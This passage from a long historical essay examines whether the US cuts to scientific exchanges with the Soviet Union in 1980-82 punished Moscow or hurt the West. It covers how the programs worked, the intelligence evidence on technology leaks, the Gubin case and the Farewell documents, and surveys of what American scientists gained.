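# Did Cutting Scientific Exchanges Punish the Soviet Union or Hurt the West?

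## What the exchanges were and what was cut

From 1959 until the Soviet Union broke up, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's laboratories, met at joint symposia and occasionally ran experiments together, under programs that both governments had to approve. In the early 1980s the United States cut these programs back to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the exile a few weeks later of Andrei Sakharov (a father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had become the country's best-known dissident), and martial law in Poland in December 1981. Defenders said the cuts punished Moscow and prevented technology transfer, here meaning the unwanted passage of militarily useful knowledge or equipment to the Soviet Union. Critics thought the West was losing its view of Soviet science, abandoning dissidents and breaking contacts it might need in a crisis. Which side was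 right depends largely on how the exchanges worked and how much of them stopped, which was much less than the word "cut" suggests.

### How an exchange worked

The legal basis for the exchanges was a cultural, technical and educational agreement that the American and Soviet governments signed in January 1958. It covered ballet companies and exhibitions as well as scientists, and diplomats renegotiated it about every two years. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academies' own history, reports that the Soviet side asked for a clause on exchanges between academies of science. Moscow also wanted technical visits. American officials cared more about getting information and culture into the Soviet Union, and they often withheld approval of technical visits as leverage. The American public was warier of exchanging scientists than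 students. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a history by a former participant, cites a December 1963 Harris poll in which 69 percent approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent favored exchanging scientists and engineers and 54 percent opposed it.

In July 1959 the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences used that clause to set up the interacademy program. Its first agreement, which the National Research Council reprints in full, provided for about twenty prominent scientists from each side to lecture and study in the other country during 1959 and 1960. Others would visit for a month to see current research, or for up to a year to work in a laboratory. The lists of preferred topics give some idea of what each academy hoped to gain. The Soviet academy asked for automatic control, information theory and the latest American spectroscopic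 apparatus, and the American academy listed cosmic rays, weather prediction and conditioned reflexes in primates.

The sending academy proposed visitors at least three months in advance, listing their names, their interests and the institutes they hoped to see. The receiving academy decided whether to accept them. The sending side paid the visitors' salaries and round-trip fares. The host paid for lodging, medical care, travel inside the country and research materials, and opened its laboratories and libraries free of charge.

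At a joint hearing on 31 January 1980, Philip Handler, the biochemist who headed the US academy, explained why the exchanges were symmetrical only on paper (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). Americans volunteered to travel or host. Soviet scientists could travel only with official approval, and Soviet hosts received whomever the authorities told them to receive. An American laboratory might invite one Soviet scientist and be offered another.

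The program depended on the government on the American side too, though university scientists had hoped it would be private. The money came largely from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, and every Soviet visitor needed an American visa. In *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Phillips (1986) complained that the State Department had granted a visa to almost any Soviet applicant in the 1970s. Screening later became much tighter. An intelligence committee called COMEX reviewed Soviet nominees in science and technology and advised the State Department, which made the final decision. According to the National Research Council, some visas barred visitors from particular laboratories or limited what American colleagues could discuss with them. Officials refused other visas over the protests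 of American hosts, who argued that their own work was already published and that they would learn more than the visitor.

Soviet officials had the same power and used it. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes an early American proposal for research on cold climates, which would have taken foreigners near missile sites and radar stations in the Arctic. "The Soviets froze up like permafrost," an American geologist reported, and the topic never won approval.

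The second channel was larger and belonged entirely to the governments. At their summits of 1972, 1973 and 1974, the two countries signed eleven agreements on cooperation in science and technology to showcase détente, the easing of tension that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were pursuing. They covered agriculture, artificial hearts, medicine and public health, atomic energy, other energy, the environment, housing, science and technology in general, space, transportation and the world ocean. (The general agreement also had eleven working groups, as Carey notes in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, so the number appears twice in the records.) An American agency ran each agreement. The National Institutes of Health ran the two medical ones, for example, and NASA ran the one on space. Most of the work was parallel research, in which each team stayed in its own laboratory, followed a jointly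 written plan, and met the other team from time to time to compare results. Almost all the American money therefore stayed in the United States, as officials often pointed out when Congress asked what it was paying for.

### How large the exchanges were

The interacademy program was small. It reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s but had shrunk to 50 by the early 1980s, a fall the National Research Council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. In January 1980, Handler testified that the program's size was 100 man-months a year each way, or about thirty people. If that round figure is right, more than half of the decline came before sanctions over Afghanistan and Sakharov could have caused it. When the academy rebuilt its program in 1985, 50 person-months cost a modest $400,000 or so a year, including staff and related activities, according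 to the National Academies' *Perestroika and Expansion of Scientific Cooperation*.

Many more people traveled under the eleven agreements. According to Phillips, nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year came under them in the late 1970s. That number cannot be compared directly with the person-months, because many of the government visitors came in delegations for brief visits, while an interacademy visitor might stay for months. Length of stay matters for technology transfer because know-how, the practical skill that people pick up by working alongside others and seldom write down, takes time to acquire.

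Politics also affected exchange numbers, which trailed political events by about two years in the period up to 1975. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* concluded that the exchanges reflected changes in relations between the two countries more than they caused them.

### The three cuts

The US government made the first cuts. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, officials drew up a list of possible responses, since published by the State Department, that included reducing exchanges, recalling the American ambassador and expelling Soviet intelligence agents. On 4 January 1980, in *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, President Carter announced that most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under consideration would be deferred. Three days later, American diplomats told the Soviet government that high-level meetings on agriculture, housing and health were suspended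 indefinitely. The US government also held back a large channel for magnetohydrodynamics experiments that was due to be shipped to a Moscow institute on 20 January. Magnetohydrodynamics generates electricity by passing hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field.

The 1980 cutback required agencies to submit every planned event under the eleven agreements to the State Department, which approved only those that served a specific American scientific interest or a humanitarian purpose. Thomas Pickering, the assistant secretary of state in charge of scientific affairs, gave the U.S. Congress examples. An American delegation on coal mining stayed home because the trip offered the United States too little. The department turned away a Soviet group on science policy because its leader, a deputy minister, was too senior. It allowed Soviet specialists in the fire resistance of buildings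 to come and six American cancer researchers to go. Agriculture was cut the most, with no activity in fiscal year 1981.

The officials deliberately left the agreements in force so that a later government could expand the exchanges again without years of negotiation. But they let the umbrella agreement of 1958 expire, and there was no replacement until Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed one at Geneva in 1985. Some of the cuts had nothing to do with Afghanistan. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, told the same hearing that the United States had already dropped work on ships in ice and on solar and thermal energy because the Soviet side had not delivered what it promised.

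The academy's cut had a different cause, Sakharov's exile. Soviet authorities sent him to the closed city of Gorky in January 1980; members of Congress wrote on 25 January that they had just received the news. The National Research Council misdates the exile to 1979, which obscures the order of events. The US government announced its cutback first, and the exile followed within about three weeks, so the cutback was not a response to the exile and did not deter it.

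The council of the US academy then voted, by 10 to 3, to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. According to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), some of the three dissenters probably wanted something harsher. The first meeting called off was a conference on laser beams and matter at the University of Arizona, to which the organizers had invited twenty Americans and fifteen Soviet scientists. Meetings on physics, experimental psychology and science policy were also called off. The council kept extending the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

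The moratorium had two large exemptions. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued throughout. (Phillips wrongly wrote in 1986 that the academy had cancelled its exchange program.) Talks on arms control were also exempt, and the academy actively sought them. A secret Soviet paper of December 1980 in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) records that the Americans had proposed exchanges of views on international security and disarmament in June and again in August of that year, during the moratorium. The government made a similar distinction. The 1980 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* records the decision of 2 January that the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons would wait in the Senate, but that officials, if asked, would say other arms-control negotiations should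 proceed.

Reagan made the third cut on 29 December 1981, when he held Moscow responsible for the repression in Poland and refused to renew the exchange agreements that were about to expire (Reagan Library, 1981). Three agreements then expired in the 1982 lapse: space on 18 May, energy on 28 June, and science and technology on 7 July. The other eight stayed in force for the time being.

Activity under the surviving agreements was roughly 20 percent of its 1979 level, according to State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder. That average is misleading because the loss was very uneven, according to one of the papers, which lists American participation in 1982 for most of the agreements.

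| Agreement | American participation in 1982 as a share of 1979 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | In force after renewal |
| Health and artificial heart (two agreements) | 54% | In force to 1987 |
| Transportation | 50% | Renewal talks ended after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |
| Environment | 45% | In force to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, but nearly inactive |
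| Science and technology | 11% | Expired July 1982 |
| World ocean | 5% | In force to December 1984 |
| Energy | 0% | Expired June 1982 |
| Housing | no figure | In force after renewal |
| Space | no figure | Expired May 1982 |

Head counts are a crude measure that can understate or overstate how much cooperation survived. By this count, work on the world ocean fell to a twentieth, yet in the same year thirteen Americans sailed on a Soviet research ship, saving the American ocean agency about $1.25 million. The same papers also describe agreements that remained in force while the work under them dwindled, because the ban on high-level contact left nobody senior enough to start new projects. The State Department said that keeping the framework had "accomplished only that". In January 1983, Reagan's directive NSDD-75 set a policy against dismantling the exchanges any further.

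Even so, some scientists scarcely noticed a break. Doel finds that many American participants remember the 1980s as the golden age of joint work, with the interacademy and environmental programs continuing through the bad years. But participants who kept going are more likely to remember the decade that way than scientists whose coal-mining or laser meetings never took place.

### Who wanted what

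Defense Department officials were the strongest advocates of isolating Soviet science. In the early 1980s they argued that it made little sense to cooperate with a country that was using every available means to gain a military edge. Phillips, of the Heritage Foundation, argued that the exchanges favored Moscow because Soviet visitors came for applied science and know-how, while Americans went mostly to study Soviet politics, history and languages. He called for strict reciprocity, a risk assessment for each program and a Defense Department review of every Soviet participant, but not for an end to exchanges.

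The White House science office under Carter supported cuts for another reason. Press told the U.S. Congress that the restrictions would deny Soviet officials "high-level contact and access to the United States which they so highly value", and that the losses were significant. He also hoped that scientists were not so naive as to think their contacts could sway the Politburo on Afghanistan or Sakharov. The two statements are compatible only if the purpose was to punish the Soviet Union rather than to get it to reverse a decision.

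The State Department applied the cuts while defending the exchanges that remained. Its papers in the Reagan Library give strengthening American science as the main reason for keeping them, especially for technical agencies such as the Energy Department. Americans used Soviet research ships and unique accelerators, and could work with leading scientists whom the Soviet authorities did not always let travel.

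The US academy took an uneasy middle position. Handler wanted to make the "signal of our repugnance" clear while keeping the channel open. He opposed any government order telling scientists to go or stay home. But when a scientist with an upcoming trip asked what he would do, Handler said he would not go.

Others thought this far too mild. Some 2,400 scientists had already pledged to suspend contact until the Soviet Union freed the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, and the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar pledge for Sakharov. The microbiologist David Apirion went to the Soviet Union on an interacademy visit in 1980 and spent a night in jail for openly visiting refuseniks, people the authorities had refused permission to emigrate. He came home convinced that the exchanges were unethical, and asked whether scientists should "sacrifice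 our principles and dignity" for the sake of progress. People disagreed then, and still do, about whether a boycott helped those it was meant to help.

### What would count as success

These people were answering different questions, so a finding that refutes one argument may not affect another. It helps to keep three tests separate.

One question is what each side lost. For the United States, the possible losses are research results, access and knowledge of Soviet work, minus any harm the cuts prevented by stopping leaks. For the Soviet Union, they are training, information and prestige. The comparison has to be with what would have happened anyway, because the National Science Foundation's budget was falling and American officials were already dropping projects that gave the United States nothing in return.

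The next is leverage, the power to change another state's conduct by threatening or imposing a loss. A cut can impose a heavy loss on Moscow and still fail as leverage if Soviet leaders preferred to bear it. Leverage is also harder to trace than loss, because the cuts to exchanges came alongside other sanctions. Carter restricted trade and moved toward an Olympic boycott in the same weeks, and Reagan, in his statement on Poland, suspended Soviet airline flights and licenses for high technology. If Moscow had given way, it would have been hard to credit the canceled symposia.

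Another reason for a boycott is protest. Someone who thinks it wrong to carry on as usual with a government that imprisons scientists can support a boycott without expecting the government to relent, so evidence that it did not relent doesn't refute their position. Evidence that a boycott left Sakharov or the refuseniks worse off would be harder to answer, because a protest on their behalf would then need a better defense than the protesters' clear conscience.

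## Intelligence evidence on leaked technology

Cutting the exchanges could make the United States safer only if Soviet visitors were taking home knowledge that ended up in weapons. Senior American officials believed they were. In January 1982 Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in the journal *Science* that Moscow exploited scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to strengthen its military. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the foreign network of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, to a "gigantic vacuum cleaner". The National Academies quoted both men at the start of an inquiry that year into how much American science was leaking.

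Officials had grounds for worry even without a proven leak. The American lead in some military technologies seemed to be shrinking. New weapons drew on lasers, microelectronics and cryptography, fields in which many university researchers did not think of their work as military. Companies paid for much of the research, so the government could not simply classify it. Détente had multiplied exchange visits, and controls designed to protect blueprints and hardware did little to stop information from passing in laboratory conversations. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the measures under discussion in Washington included tighter export controls, more counterintelligence and efforts to get academics to limit Soviet access to their research.

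### How Moscow collected technology

The CIA's secret paper *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (February 1982) describes these acquisitions as a national program approved at the top of the Communist Party and the government. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the development and production of Soviet weapons, set the program's priorities.

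The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes in much more detail how the commission worked. Designers in twelve industrial ministries asked for Western documents or equipment. The commission turned the requests it approved into "requirements", each with a priority and a spending limit, and assigned them to the collecting agencies. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, which American analysts valued at roughly $1.4 billion. One requirement from the early 1980s was for an American machine that tested semiconductor memory. Soviet agents got one, and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work. Every year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the commission reported the results to the leadership.

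The KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, did most of the collecting. The KGB's directorate for science and technology had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific information as part of their duties. KGB officers often posed as science attachés or trade officials, and some traveled as members of academic exchanges. The East European intelligence services also collected for Moscow, often in return for economic favors.

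American officials distrusted the exchanges partly because the Soviet organizations that ran them also collected Western technology. The State Committee for Science and Technology arranged cooperation agreements with Western governments. It also took collection requirements from the Military-Industrial Commission, processed the incoming material and monitored how well the defense industries used it. The CIA reported that when the committee could not get something openly, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly. The Soviet Academy of Sciences also took requirements from the commission.

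The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) advises readers to assume that almost all Soviet technical visitors to the United States were briefed on what to look for. They certainly had to report on their trips when they got home, and there was evidence that a good report improved a scientist's chances of traveling again. Even a scientist with no interest in spying therefore had a reason to bring something back. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that American agencies knew of an intelligence affiliation for only a small percentage of the several thousand Soviets who came each year on exchanges, though the number with intelligence tasks was significantly higher among the scientific visitors.

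### Why know-how worried the agencies

A Soviet physicist could read American journals in Moscow, so the argument for cutting visits depended on what the journals left out. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a Rand Corporation study prepared for the academies' inquiry, divides scientific information into theory, knowledge of who is working on what, know-how, and laboratory equipment. Soviet scientists often equaled Western ones in theory but fell behind as the work got closer to hardware, and they frequently lacked know-how. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber, and later officials ordered engineers to copy American integrated circuits. Copying usually took years, and the people who did it complained that it had set back their own work by almost as long.

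According to the National Academies' *Improving the Current System*, technology leaks from the research community most effectively when people pass on know-how in long working relationships and apprenticeships. Short visits and delegations were less worrying by this account, though visitors could still learn which lines of research were promising and which had failed.

Most visitors came from civilian institutes, but Alexander found that Soviet civilian science had been moving closer to the military since the late 1960s. The leadership encouraged institutes to earn money from contracts, and the military could offer them scarce equipment and materials. Counts based on what former Soviet scientists reported suggested that almost half of the Soviet academy's institutes had done some military research. Alexander concluded that Soviet scientists' contacts with the West had become more likely to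 help the Soviet military. Alexander warned that the evidence from émigrés was incomplete, but it made the distinction between a civilian visitor and a weapons scientist hard to rely on.

The agencies were especially concerned about the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), an American body that exchanged graduate students and young faculty. The Soviet side proposed about 50 programs a year for these students and faculty. The CIA reported in its 1982 paper that in each of the previous two years, reviewers had found more than a third of these programs completely unacceptable because the United States might lose technology, and that many others had needed changes. Candidates wanted to work on microelectronics, computers, composite materials and sensors. Phillips counted eleven visitors in a decade from one Moscow institute known for training military researchers.

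Soviet scientists were also bound by secrecy rules that Americans were not. Phillips wrote that a 1983 Soviet law was so broad that a scientist could hardly tell a foreigner anything professional without permission from the secret police, and could get up to eight years of hard labor for doing so. The CIA described an East European service that invited American professors to teach in order to choose which of them to recruit. A defector said that the service often didn't need to recruit them, "since they are so talkative".

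The CIA, however, did not trace any of its detailed examples of damage to a scientific exchange. The examples include plans for a giant American transport aircraft, which Soviet intelligence was thought to have stolen, and machines for grinding precision bearings, which an American firm sold legally. Japan and Sweden sold two huge floating drydocks, which the Soviet navy then used to repair its warships. The CIA believed that the overwhelming share of militarily significant technology came through secret acquisition and illegal trade, and the rest through legal trade and open sources. Inman (1982), writing as acting director of central intelligence, sent Congress an unclassified version of the intelligence agencies' paper in April.

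### What the Corson panel found

The academies gave their inquiry to a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer briefed the whole panel at the secret level. Six members with higher clearances, including John Deutch, who later became director of the CIA, then met intelligence officials twice more, in May and June 1982.

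The panel described technology transfer in four steps: an adversary tries to obtain information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. A leak does military damage only if all four happen. The evidence got weaker with each step. Officials had plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts. They could document isolated cases of serious loss, but none involved open scientific communication. They had incomplete information about absorption and mostly fragments about military results.

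The panel's best-known numbers come from Admiral Bobby Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 11 May 1982. He said Soviet and East European intelligence services had acquired about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that Moscow obtained. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organizations, and only "a small percentage" came from scientists and students.

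Inman's figures are best read as informed estimates by people who had seen the files. The 70 percent includes material that the intelligence services collected openly, so it does not measure theft. An exchange visitor working for the KGB might also count toward the intelligence services' share. The interagency committee had begun work only in late 1981 and had not yet organized its data to show how much came from science or from most other sources.

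The panel also asked representatives of all the American intelligence agencies for specific evidence that information from academic sources had damaged national security. They had none, but they did describe misconduct by visitors. Some visitors had worked outside their agreed fields or tried to get around travel limits. Others had spent a suspicious amount of time in libraries, reading about unrelated subjects. One or two had taken part in plainly illegal intelligence work. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in an identifiable Soviet weapon. Deutch and colleagues were unimpressed by the suspicion about libraries, since by that standard "most American researchers would seem suspect" on their own campuses.

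The panel itself called this failure to find damage open to varying interpretations. To show that a visit did harm, an analyst would have to trace a piece of information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon, and then do the same for enough other cases to support a general conclusion. Deutch and colleagues compared this to finding a "needle in the haystack". The agencies had also put most of their effort into the larger channels of loss, and had kept no adequate record of how many visits they had blocked. If nobody looked hard for small leaks, the failure to find any is weak evidence that there were none.

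But COMEX, the intelligence committee that screened Soviet nominees, had followed Communist visitors since the mid-1950s. Its inability to name a single damaging visit is therefore stronger evidence than the agencies' inability to name a damaging journal article. It does not show that unscreened visits would have been harmless, because screening may be one reason for the good record, as Deutch and colleagues thought it was.

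COMEX formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programs it screened and judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total, posed significant problems. That is far lower than the rejection rate for IREX proposals, which was one in three. The figures are compatible if the risk was concentrated in a few long visits to sensitive laboratories. Even when COMEX was worried about a program, it usually suggested a change of topic or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

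### Sergei Gubin at Michigan

One visit shows how hard it is to establish the later steps. Phillips described it in a Heritage Foundation paper whose last page carries the signature of Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist in Soviet studies. The paper's source was Carlucci's letter in *Science*. The CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982) records that Carlucci was replying to William Carey of that journal, who had written to him about a Defense Department brochure on Soviet military power. COMEX considered the letters worth circulating.

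In 1976 and 1977, Sergei Gubin studied fuel-air explosives in the mechanical engineering department of the University of Michigan. These weapons spread a cloud of fuel droplets that mixes with the air, then detonate it. Gubin came from an engineering physics institute in Moscow that trained specialists for military research, and his professor at Michigan was a consultant to the US Navy on fuel-air explosives. After returning home, Gubin continued to work on these weapons.

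The first step, an attempt, is plausible because Gubin's institute had military ties and his subject was a weapon. But Phillips reported no evidence that the Military-Industrial Commission or the KGB had told Gubin what to find out.

The second step, transfer, very likely happened in some form, because a capable researcher would almost certainly learn something from spending so long with an expert. The agencies worried about exactly this kind of visit. But the evidence includes no description of anything he learned that he could not have read in Moscow, and no sign that he saw his professor's work for the Navy.

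Gubin kept working on the same kind of weapon, which is some evidence of absorption but is hard to interpret. If he was already an expert before he went to Michigan, his later work may have depended heavily on what he learned there or hardly at all.

Nobody identified a Soviet weapon that was better because of the visit, so the fourth step is missing. The Defense Department's 1985 paper rates Soviet explosives technology for tactical weapons as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better, so it would be wrong to assume that Gubin was filling a gap. He could still have brought home something useful, and the same paper describes Soviet armor designers using Western technology to improve a capability that was already as good as the West's.

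Intelligence officials briefed the Corson panel months after Carlucci's letter appeared, when they had every reason to mention Gubin, yet the panel could not link any visit to a military gain. Gubin's case would have justified refusing that topic or moving him to another laboratory, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much damage exchanges did in general.

### What the Farewell documents added

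In France in 1981, a KGB officer code-named Farewell began giving the West detailed information on how Moscow collected technology. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 study of export controls, identifies Farewell's papers as an important source for the Defense Department's 1985 update. The papers let American analysts see what Soviet officials believed they had gained. The Corson subpanel's unclassified memorandum does not mention the papers.

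The papers show that the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements between 1976 and 1980. By the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western documents or hardware. The papers also contained evidence about absorption, on which the Corson panel had found very little. Soviet designers used about half of the hardware that arrived each year and a fifth of the documents. In one case, documents that the KGB and the GRU had obtained on the radar of the American F-18 fighter became the technical basis for new Soviet fighter radars and saved about five years of development.

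Tracing a leak all the way to a weapon had looked nearly impossible in 1982, but the F-18 case shows that the West could sometimes do it once it had the recipient's own records. If exchange visitors had been a major source of military technology, those records should have contained some sign of it.

According to the update, the Soviet academy, the State Committee for Science and Technology and a committee for foreign economic relations together satisfied about 20 percent of all fulfilled requirements, but only about 5 percent of those that Soviet officials considered most significant. Intelligence services obtained about 90 percent of the most significant items. Only 5 to 10 percent of the 3,500 requirements were in that top group, so the three organizations' share would be roughly 9 to 18 important acquisitions from all countries over five years.

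Even this includes more than what came through exchanges with the United States, because the three organizations also collected at conferences and business meetings in many countries. Phillips missed this distinction and presented a list of their acquisitions, including data on composite materials for missiles and on sonar for submarines, as things Moscow had learned through scientific exchanges with the United States. The Defense Department had attributed them only to the three organizations' worldwide collecting.

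The 5 percent could also be too low. Anything KGB officers collected while posing as exchange scholars would be credited to the KGB. A visitor might also identify an American laboratory with something worth stealing, or a scientist who might be open to recruitment, and a spy could then do the stealing or recruiting. Phillips argued that firsthand knowledge of American science helped Moscow plan its illegal acquisitions, and the Defense Department reported that Soviet collectors at universities looked for possible recruits. A table that lists each acquisition under the agency that delivered it would not show this kind of help, and nobody has quantified it.

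The update has more evidence that the Soviets were interested in American universities than that they obtained technology from them. Soviet collection directives named about 20 American universities as sources in the late 1970s and more than 60 by the early 1980s. Most of the requests were for applied technology and engineering. The directives listed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a source on alloys, aerodynamics, aircraft controls and high-energy lasers. This supports the intelligence agencies' warning, which the Corson panel had declined to endorse, that Moscow was turning toward universities. But the directives only show what Moscow wanted. The Defense Department also found a rough match between what Soviet weapons researchers needed from particular universities and the backgrounds of the Soviet bloc scientists who visited them, but said there was "little data" to show that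 specific scientists had orders to collect for military projects.

Soviet officials may also have exaggerated their successes. The collectors reported to superiors who controlled their budgets, and the 1987 study warned that they had an interest in inflating their results. The Defense Department acknowledged the tendency but thought the estimates of money saved were, if anything, too low. Its separate attempt to convert such savings into a total cost to the West did not persuade the academies' experts.

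### Did the later studies change the picture?

They made the overall leak look larger and better organized than it had in 1982, without making the exchanges look more important. The 1987 study ranked espionage first among the channels that strengthened the Soviet military, followed by the illegal diversion of controlled goods and then the acquisition of uncontrolled technology. It did not list exchanges among the main channels. Since the study was about export controls, that omission is weaker evidence than the figures in the 1985 update, but it supports the same conclusion.

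The two studies disagreed about what Moscow had gained from this effort. The Defense Department thought that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key areas, and that in microelectronics the lead had fallen from ten to twelve years to four to six. The academies' panel judged that in most technology with both civilian and military uses, the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind and did not appear to be catching up. It suggested that copying outdated Western equipment might even have kept the gap open. Microelectronics may have been an exception. If so, we can learn little about exchanges from it, because the Defense Department attributed the gains there mostly to illegal purchases of manufacturing equipment, of which it counted more than 2,500 major pieces.

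Knowledge from a university also fit poorly with how Soviet engineers designed weapons. According to Alexander, designers preferred familiar components because suppliers were unreliable and customers punished failure. They usually would not use new science until it had matured elsewhere. The exceptions were large, high-priority projects such as laser weapons, in which academy institutes played a major part. A visitor's know-how would therefore usually take years to affect a weapon, if it ever did, although it might help sooner in those few projects.

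Inman, the academies and the Defense Department all attributed only a small part of the military loss to scientific channels. Their agreement is more convincing because both sides had interests in the dispute. The US academy ran one of the exchange programs under suspicion, and the Defense Department wanted tighter controls. Their combined evidence makes a large leak through the exchanges unlikely, but it can't exclude a few harmful visits that nobody traced. Another secret study in the CIA's files described the damage from all the channels together as "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable", although nobody identified the damage from exchanges alone.

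### What a cut could stop

Moscow would have kept its main sources even if bilateral exchanges had ended completely. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that Soviet collectors acquired each year were unclassified. Reports by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and saved the Soviets years of work on their own space shuttle. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps as many as 100,000, sorted and distributed open technical literature from abroad.

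The KGB and the GRU also collected information on radar, optics and other subjects at international conferences, and Soviet officials judged some of it to be among their most significant acquisitions. The academy moratorium did not cover these conferences. Soviet scientists could also visit laboratories in Western Europe and Japan, and East European visitors could move around the United States more freely than Soviet ones.

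Cutting official exchanges could shift visitors to private ones, which were already increasing. Intelligence officials told Deutch and colleagues that exchanges outside the official programs would be considerably harder to monitor. Americans who took part in exchanges had also brought back significant intelligence on Soviet military technology, and the United States would lose this source if the visits stopped.

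Cutting exchanges could stop the transfer of know-how. Alexander thought know-how was easier to control than theory because transferring it takes time and needs an active host, and because the visitor's purpose is often visible. But to be useful, a cut would have to reduce long visits to sensitive laboratories. The 1980 cuts fell most heavily on meetings and delegations and spared individual interacademy visits, although IREX did reduce its Soviet program. The cuts also missed two of the three visits that the Heritage paper implied were dangerous, both of which overlapped with them. Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy studied aircraft that skim just above the surface at Michigan in 1979 and 1980, and Talis Bachman, an Estonian psychologist, studied the interaction of people and machines at Vanderbilt University in 1980 and 1981.

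Screening suited the problem better than ending exchanges, because officials could refuse one topic or laboratory without sending everyone home. But officials could still make mistakes. The Corson panel found that the agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet work in a given field, and an official who could not judge a proposal was safest refusing it. The panel recommended an academic advisory group for COMEX. The Defense Department was alarmed in 1985, but it did not ask for an end to exchanges either. Its paper lists screening high-risk visitors among the useful steps Western governments were taking, and describes it as a way to "strengthen the spirit and integrity of academic exchanges".

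## Reviews and surveys of what each side learned

The intelligence files deal mainly with what Moscow might have gained from the exchanges. Several reviewers tried to work out what the United States had gained, usually by asking American scientists who had taken part.

### The Kaysen panel

In 1977 a panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed the interacademy program for the US academy, which had run it for eighteen years. The panel surveyed more than 100 American participants. According to the National Research Council, the panel found substantial scientific benefits to the United States, but thought Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. It expected the exchange to become more equal.

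The panel nevertheless judged the program worthwhile, even though much larger government exchanges were under way. It valued the program more for the chance to keep up with Soviet science and bring Soviet scientists into the international community than for specific research results. The program also gave the academy and individual Americans a way to protest human-rights abuses. The panel was not very worried about technology transfer, because the program concentrated on basic research.

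The panel could accept an unequal exchange because only some of its aims concerned American science. It also wanted to train young scientists, support colleagues working under repression, reduce political tension and promote trade. The first aim on its list was to build world science, and an American who taught a Soviet physicist a new method helped to do that. Someone who wanted strict reciprocity, as Phillips did, would count the same lesson as a loss.

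The academy was reviewing its own program and the survey respondents were judging their own trips, so both had reasons to be generous. This makes the admission that Americans taught more than they learned more believable than the verdict that the program was worth continuing. But the admission was still an impression, and a survey like this can't measure how much either side would have known without the visits.

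### The science and technology agreement

In *Cooperation in Science and Technology* (1986), Catherine Ailes, an analyst at the research institute SRI International, and Arthur Pardee, a consultant, evaluated the general science and technology agreement after it had lapsed. They examined its aims, its organization and the projects of its eleven working groups, covering the American experience from 1972 to 1982. Carey, who reviewed the book, reports that a few groups started quickly and did respectable work, several others had little to show by the end, and a few that had started late were cut off when the agreement lapsed.

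The groups that had accomplished little after ten years were probably no great loss. The groups that started late are harder to judge, because the 1982 lapse ended their work before anyone could see whether it would succeed.

Exchanges often started slowly. Robert Byrnes's *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports about 150 participants in the working groups' brief meetings in 1973. Three years after the agreement was signed, only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under it. A count of travelers in the mid-1970s would therefore greatly overstate how much science a cut could have interrupted.

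The United States benefited from at least one project, on polymer concretes, which contain plastic resins. According to a State Department paper from about early 1984 in the Reagan Library folder, the American participant used information from the project to win a contract for building MX missile bases. American officials had worried for years that exchanges would help the Soviet military, but this one helped an American missile program. The department suggested continuing the project under the housing agreement, which was still in force.

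### Focused projects between equals

Cooperation in oceanography got better reviews. In 1976 a researcher at the Congressional Research Service asked leading American oceanographers what they thought of the world ocean agreement. Their replies appear in Nierenberg, Wooster, Maxwell and colleagues (1976), *Correspondence to Dr. Herman T. Franssen*. William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, called it the most successful of the many international programs he had worked on. He thought it worked because the leaders chose only projects that interested ordinary scientists and for which they had enough ships, money and people.

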